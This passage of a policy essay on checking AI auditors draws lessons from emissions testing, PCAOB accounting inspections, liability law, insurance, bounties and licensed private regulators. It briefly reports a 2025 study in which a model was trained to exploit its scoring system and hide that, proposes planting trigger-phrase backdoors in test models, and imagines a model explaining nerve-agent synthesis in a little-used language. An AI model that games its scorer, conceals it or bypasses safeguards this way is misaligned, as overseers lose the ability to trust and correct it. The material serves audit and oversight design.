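If two teams search the same system separately, a regulator can estimate the total number of faults from how many both teams find. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the teams find eight and six faults, and four are the same, the estimated total is 12 (8 × 6 ÷ 4). The teams have found ten of them, so about two remain. If only two are the same, the estimated total is 24, and half are still undiscovered. The estimate is usually too low, because both teams find the easy faults and miss the hard ones. It still gives the regulator a rough idea of how many faults the teams have missed, which a single report can't.

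Planted faults measure a team's skill more directly. The office could, for example, have someone train a test copy of a model to give dangerous answers when a prompt contains an odd phrase.

Researchers at Anthropic and other organisations tried something similar in 2025. They trained a model to exploit mistakes in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams that hadn't been told about this then looked for the problem. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The experiment tested only one fault, but it suggests that an auditor's poor score may reflect poor access as well as poor skill, so the office would have to give competing auditors the same access.

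Ten planted faults would give only a rough grade. A team that finds seven scores 70%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The office would need dozens of faults to rank teams of similar ability. The developer also shouldn't plant the faults alone, because it could tell a friendly auditor where to look. Auditors who know what kinds of faults the office tends to plant will practise finding those.

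### California grades garages by what happens next

California's vehicle emissions programme, Smog Check, combines several of these checks. Most older cars need a test every two years at a private station that the owner chooses. The same arrangement made New York's garages lenient, but since 2013 California has graded stations under a voluntary scheme called STAR.

The follow-up pass rate, an important part of the grade, measures how the cars that a station passed do at their next inspection. The State of California's *California Code of Regulations* requires comparing them with similar cars, adjusting for mileage, the type of test, the time since the last certificate and whether the car initially failed its previous inspection. A station that passes dirty cars should therefore score lower when another station tests them two years later. One way to qualify for STAR, according to the Bureau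 of Automotive Repair's *STAR Certification*, is for every inspector at the station to score at least 0.40.

A good grade brings a station more customers. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *STAR Program FAQ* explains that only STAR stations may inspect "directed" vehicles, which include most cars from 1999 or earlier and the newer cars most likely to fail, and "gross polluters", which emit far more than the limit. The owners of these cars have the most reason to look for a lenient station, and the state sends them to stations that would lose business by being lenient. According to the Bureau's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026), 49% of stations had STAR certification in 2025, and they did 83% of the tests.

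The state also checks the grades with roadside tests. Highway patrol officers direct randomly selected cars to an inspection area, where the agency's staff test them again if the driver agrees. Cars from stations with a follow-up score of 0.9 or more failed these tests less often than cars from low-scoring stations. The share of all cars that failed at the roadside, adjusted for the mix of car ages, fell from 19% in 2018 to 14% in 2025.

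This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the grades made stations more honest. Careful owners may choose better stations, and drivers who know their car pollutes heavily may refuse the roadside test. The state was also punishing fraud during the same period. Between 2016 and 2025, cases that the agency built from test data alone led to 1,356 licence revocations. In separate investigations, its staff go undercover with cars that have planted defects. Some fraud continues, including "clean plugging", a modern version of the donor-car method used in Mexico City. A technician connects the test equipment to a different car or to a device that simulates one.

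Most worryingly, in 2024 and 2025, 65% of cars that had failed their inspection before passing it failed again at the roadside within a year. The sample was only 125 cars, and the rate was 30% in the previous two years, but both rates are far above the 13% or 14% for cars that passed the first time. Some owners had probably paid for a temporary repair or a false pass.

The grade also has a weakness that would carry over to other industries. It compares each station with the average, so if every station became equally lenient, nobody's score would fall. A corrupt station's score is also protected if a dirty car it passed then goes to another corrupt station. The roadside tests are valuable because they don't depend on what any station reported.

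Copying STAR for frontier AI would be difficult, mainly because an auditor may write only two reports a year. The average Californian station tests 1,500 cars a year, and the state won't grade a station that has tested too few. The developer may also have replaced the models by the time anyone learns how they performed. The method suits hiring tools better, because an auditor with 100 small clients produces enough reports to grade, and a different auditor could repeat each calculation the next year.

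### Inspecting the accountants

The largest experiment in checking auditors is in US financial auditing, where companies still choose and pay their auditors. After accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Its inspectors select some audits of listed companies, read the auditors' files and report the deficiencies they find.

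In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) studied audits of companies' internal controls, which are safeguards against errors and fraud in their accounts. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in these audits, auditors responded by issuing more adverse opinions, which inform investors that a client's controls have a serious weakness. The additional adverse opinions went to clients that deserved them, so auditors weren't simply protecting themselves by criticising everyone. Fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work.

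Auditors became more willing to give paying clients bad news because an inspector might read their files. This is the best evidence that a regulator can improve audits without taking over the choice of auditor. But these auditors had detailed written standards to follow, so an inspector could say exactly what they had left out. An inspector reviewing searches for faults in AI systems would have much less to compare them with.

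Inspections work less well if auditors can predict them. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* studied accountancy firms' checks on their own staff. These checks are often predictable, and teams put more effort into the audits that their firm later inspects. Teams that get a good rating then return to their previous level of effort, while those that get a bad one work harder on that client's later audits. An AI regulator should therefore wait until auditors have finished their searches before choosing which ones to check, and shouldn't exempt a firm because it did well last time.

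The PCAOB has faced threats to its existence, budget battles, salary cuts and the replacement of nearly all its members, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms must hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. But the board is still operating. In November it adopted a plan to 2030 and a budget that the SEC still has to approve, according to Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

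The PCAOB is also changing its inspections. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Demetrios Logothetis said that inspectors currently draw conclusions about a whole firm from a non-statistical sample of its audits. He wants them to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control, and to use less predictable reviews of individual audits to check whether the system works. This makes sense because a bad system can spoil thousands of audits. But staff can ignore even an excellent manual, so much depends on how many audits the inspectors still read.

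Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) have recently found far fewer deficiencies in audits by the four largest accountancy firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a drop by chance at 1 in 14,000. The audits may have improved, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. The board hasn't said which, and outsiders can't tell from the number of deficiencies alone. A regulator that also planted faults could tell these explanations apart, because it would know how many planted faults there were to find.

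Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Congress allowed exactly two certified accountants on the PCAOB's board, to limit the profession's influence over its own regulator. An AI board would need a comparable limit on members from AI developers and evaluators, though it would struggle to find enough experts who came from neither.

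### Who can sue an auditor?

Lawsuits could punish auditors for false passes even without inspectors. A developer can sue its auditor for breach of contract, but a developer that wanted a lenient report has no reason to complain until something goes wrong. The people who most need to sue are not parties to the contract.

Courts have often been reluctant to let people who relied on a careless audit sue the auditor. In a 1931 New York case, accountants had approved the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was insolvent, and a lender who relied on it lost money. The court wouldn't let the lender sue for ordinary carelessness, because almost anyone might rely on a balance sheet and the accountants' liability would have no limit, but it left open a claim for fraud. Courts have been more willing to allow such suits when someone is physically hurt. In 1969 a California court let a woman who slipped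 in her new shoes sue the magazine publisher whose seal of approval had persuaded her to buy them.

Someone hurt in an attack that a chatbot assisted will never have read the chatbot's audit report. Even if a court lets the victim sue the auditor anyway, as French courts did with the breast implant patients, the victim may be unable to prove that the auditor caused the harm. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the auditor had been careful. In the earlier example, a competent tester had a 40% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in three weeks. An auditor who never looked could therefore win by arguing that a careful search would probably have missed the flaw too.

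A legislature could solve this by making the auditor pay in proportion, so that one who never looked would owe 40% of the damage. But a small auditor with $5 million can't pay 40% of $10 billion, and it can lose no more than $5 million however large the catastrophe. The law could require auditors to carry insurance, which would make more money available to pay damages, but an insurer would cover only a small part of a loss that size.

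Heavy liability can also make reports less useful, as it seems to have done with credit ratings, and an AI auditor who fears ruin could refuse to audit the riskiest developers. The federal FRONTIER Act, by contrast, protects its licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits. A middle course would be to hold auditors liable for skipping work they said they had done. A court can judge this from the auditor's logs, and an honest auditor who missed a fault through bad luck would face little risk of liability.

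### What an insurer can price

Insurers have the strongest reason to buy good audits when losses are frequent and moderate. Suppose a developer's chatbot causes 1,000 claims a year at $20,000 each, and an audit would prevent a tenth of them. The audit would save the insurer $2 million a year, so the insurer would pay $500,000 for it, and would notice within a year or two if the auditor did poor work.

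Suppose the same developer has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a $10 billion catastrophe, and an audit would reduce that chance to 0.9%. The audit is worth $10 million a year to society. But if the policy pays at most $50 million, the audit is worth only $50,000 a year to the insurer, which won't buy it. Insurance would therefore lead auditors to focus on faults that produce many claims.

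The insurer would also be guessing at the 1%. Even if insurers had watched developers for a combined 100 years without a catastrophe, the yearly chance could plausibly be as high as 3%, so a fair price for a $50 million policy could be anywhere from almost nothing to $1.5 million a year. And because thousands of businesses use the same few models, one fault could cause claims from all of them at once, which is the kind of loss insurers most want to avoid.

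Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide these requests quickly so that companies know whether they are covered. They also want governments to buy frontier AI only from developers whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. That would create demand for insurance, and probably for audits, but governments might accept policies with low coverage limits.

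A legislature could make developers share the larger losses, as American nuclear plant operators must do when losses exceed their private insurance. If six developers each had to pay part of the others' damages, each would want the others to have strict auditors. But they might also agree among themselves that nobody's auditor should be too strict.

### Bounties and protection for outside researchers

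A company that offers a bounty pays for faults found rather than for an auditor's time. Software companies have long offered bounties for security weaknesses, and some AI developers now offer them for ways to get around their models' safeguards. Finders earn nothing for reporting that there are no faults, and they don't need the company to hire them again.

However, the company usually writes the rules. It decides which faults qualify and may forbid the finder from publishing. A public fund could pay finders instead, or hear appeals from people whose reports a developer has rejected.

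Bounties suit short searches that many people can try. Suppose a search takes 200 hours, costs the researcher $30,000 in time and computing, and has a 5% chance of success. The bounty would have to be at least $600,000 to make the search worthwhile, and most researchers couldn't afford 20 attempts before collecting it. Long searches therefore need fees that are paid whether or not the researcher finds a fault. A high bounty also attracts exaggerated and duplicate claims, which someone has to sort out, and it encourages strangers to look for information that could help a criminal.

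Researchers also need protection, because many companies' terms of use forbid the attacks that testers have to attempt. Special permission doesn't always help. For example, a tester whose accounts are exempt from monitoring can't check a developer's claim that it can spot a criminal who splits a dangerous task among several accounts. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose safe harbours, rules that protect good-faith researchers from punishment for breaking the terms. The protection would apply only to those who follow established good practice, so a careless tester who caused harm would still be liable.

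### Licensed private regulators

In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed going further than private auditing. Under their plan, the government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. These regulators could be empowered to fine companies or revoke their licences, and would compete to find better and cheaper methods. California's SB 813 adopts the idea of state-approved private regulators but doesn't require AI companies to hire them.

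Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies the related problem of how the government should pay private regulators to make them vigilant.

In the model, a regulator first chooses to be thorough or careless. In the main example, a thorough regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a careless one has no chance. AI companies then race to develop a new system, and can go faster by skipping safety work, at the risk of a disaster. Some companies always do the safety work, some never do, and others look at their regulator first and do it only if the regulator is thorough.

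Bova and colleagues compared two ways of paying regulators. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows the regulator's profit under each when being thorough costs 1 and the payment is 1.2.

| What the companies do | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: careless |
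|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under the bounty, a thorough regulator deters the companies from unsafe behavior, so it catches nobody and loses money. It does better by being careless, and the companies then become unsafe again. A bigger bounty wouldn't help, because there would still be nobody to catch. Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator still gets paid when it has deterred the companies.

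If careless regulators never catch anyone, the vigilant payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough. If they catch unsafe companies with probability *p*, the payment *g* has to satisfy

*g* > *extra cost* / (1 − *p*²)

since a careless regulator will then sometimes keep its payment by luck.

Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied whoever was doing well. Under the vigilant incentive, many regulators became thorough, but not all, because once companies are reliably safe, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2 (first row of the table). Regulators then become complacent, and some companies become unsafe again.

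In the simulation, a thorough government regulator reduced risk more than a private market of regulators did, but it also slowed companies down when the danger was too small to justify it. Private regulators made this mistake less often, because they stopped investing when they couldn't change what companies did. This favours private regulators only if unnecessary caution does significant harm. When the simulation included large harms to people outside the industry, over-regulation mattered much less.

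The model matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out auditor shopping, in which companies choose a lenient one. It also assumes that companies can see how thorough their regulator is, and that the government always discovers what a careless regulator missed. The last assumption is the least plausible, because a government that could always do this would have little need for private regulators.

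In the earlier pair of audits, the thorough one cost $400,000 more than the quick one. If the government discovers only 10% of what careless auditors miss, an auditor who is caught has to lose at least $4 million to make carelessness unprofitable. Taking back a $480,000 payment would be far too little. The auditor would have to post a bond or have a valuable licence to lose, and the government would have to look for missed faults itself, through second searches, planted faults or bounties.

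The result about bounties applies when companies can see how thorough a regulator is. Bounties for outsiders may still work, because a company can't observe thousands of anonymous researchers and relax when they stop looking. But the result is a good reason not to pay an assigned auditor only for the faults she finds, since she should also be paid if the prospect of her audit has already led the developer to fix everything.

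### Six developers and one fund

Suppose a legislature combines these rules for six frontier developers. Each developer pays a hypothetical $2 million a year into a fund, and a public office spends the resulting $12 million.

| Work | Yearly budget | Who chooses who does it? | Who checks it? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance audit of each developer | $3 million | The office, for a single four-year term | A second auditor repeats a random sample | The office and developer at once; the public gets a summary |
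| Search for faults at each developer | $6 million | The office, by a draw that favours firms with better scores | The office, using the work in the next row | The office and developer at once; the public after a repair or a deadline |
| A second search at one developer, planted faults and repeat checks | $2 million | The office, which tells nobody in advance | An outside panel reviews the scoring | The public sees each firm's score |
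| Bounties | $1 million | Anyone may try | The office, with appeals to the panel | The same as for a search |

No firm may do both the compliance audit and the search for faults at the same developer, and neither firm may sell the developer advice. The compliance auditor works through a fixed list and has little reason to skip items, because another auditor may repeat the checks. The search firm gets $1 million whether or not it finds anything, and must keep a log of what it tried.

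In March, the search firm finds that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in a language that few of the developer's staff speak. It tells the developer and the office on the same day. In April, the compliance auditor correctly reports that the developer ran every test it had promised. The developer can't dismiss either firm, and the law requires it to repair the fault or withdraw the model by a deadline. Without that duty, the search firm's finding might have embarrassed the developer but wouldn't have required it to fix anything.

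If the search firm had missed the fault and a bounty hunter had found it in June, the office would have read the firm's log. If the log showed many varied attempts, the firm would lose some of its score and therefore some future work, but a careful firm could survive that. If the log showed attacks copied from the internet, the firm would lose its fee and its bond, which together are worth more than it saved by skimping on the search.

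The remaining weakness is that the office can reward only the discovery of faults that somebody eventually finds. Suppose half of a model's faults are of familiar kinds, and a good firm finds 80% of these. The other half are of kinds nobody has thought of, and the firm finds none of them, so it finds 40% of all the faults. But the office can plant only the kinds it knows about, so it scores the firm at 80%.

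A second search doesn't help much if both firms share a blind spot. If each firm had an independent 40% chance of finding any fault, together they would miss 36% of faults. With a shared blind spot, they miss 52%, and their agreement about the familiar faults makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. The office could spend part of its budget on people from outside the field, such as chemists and fraud investigators, who may think of something the testers haven't. It would have to pay them for several years without knowing whether they were any good.
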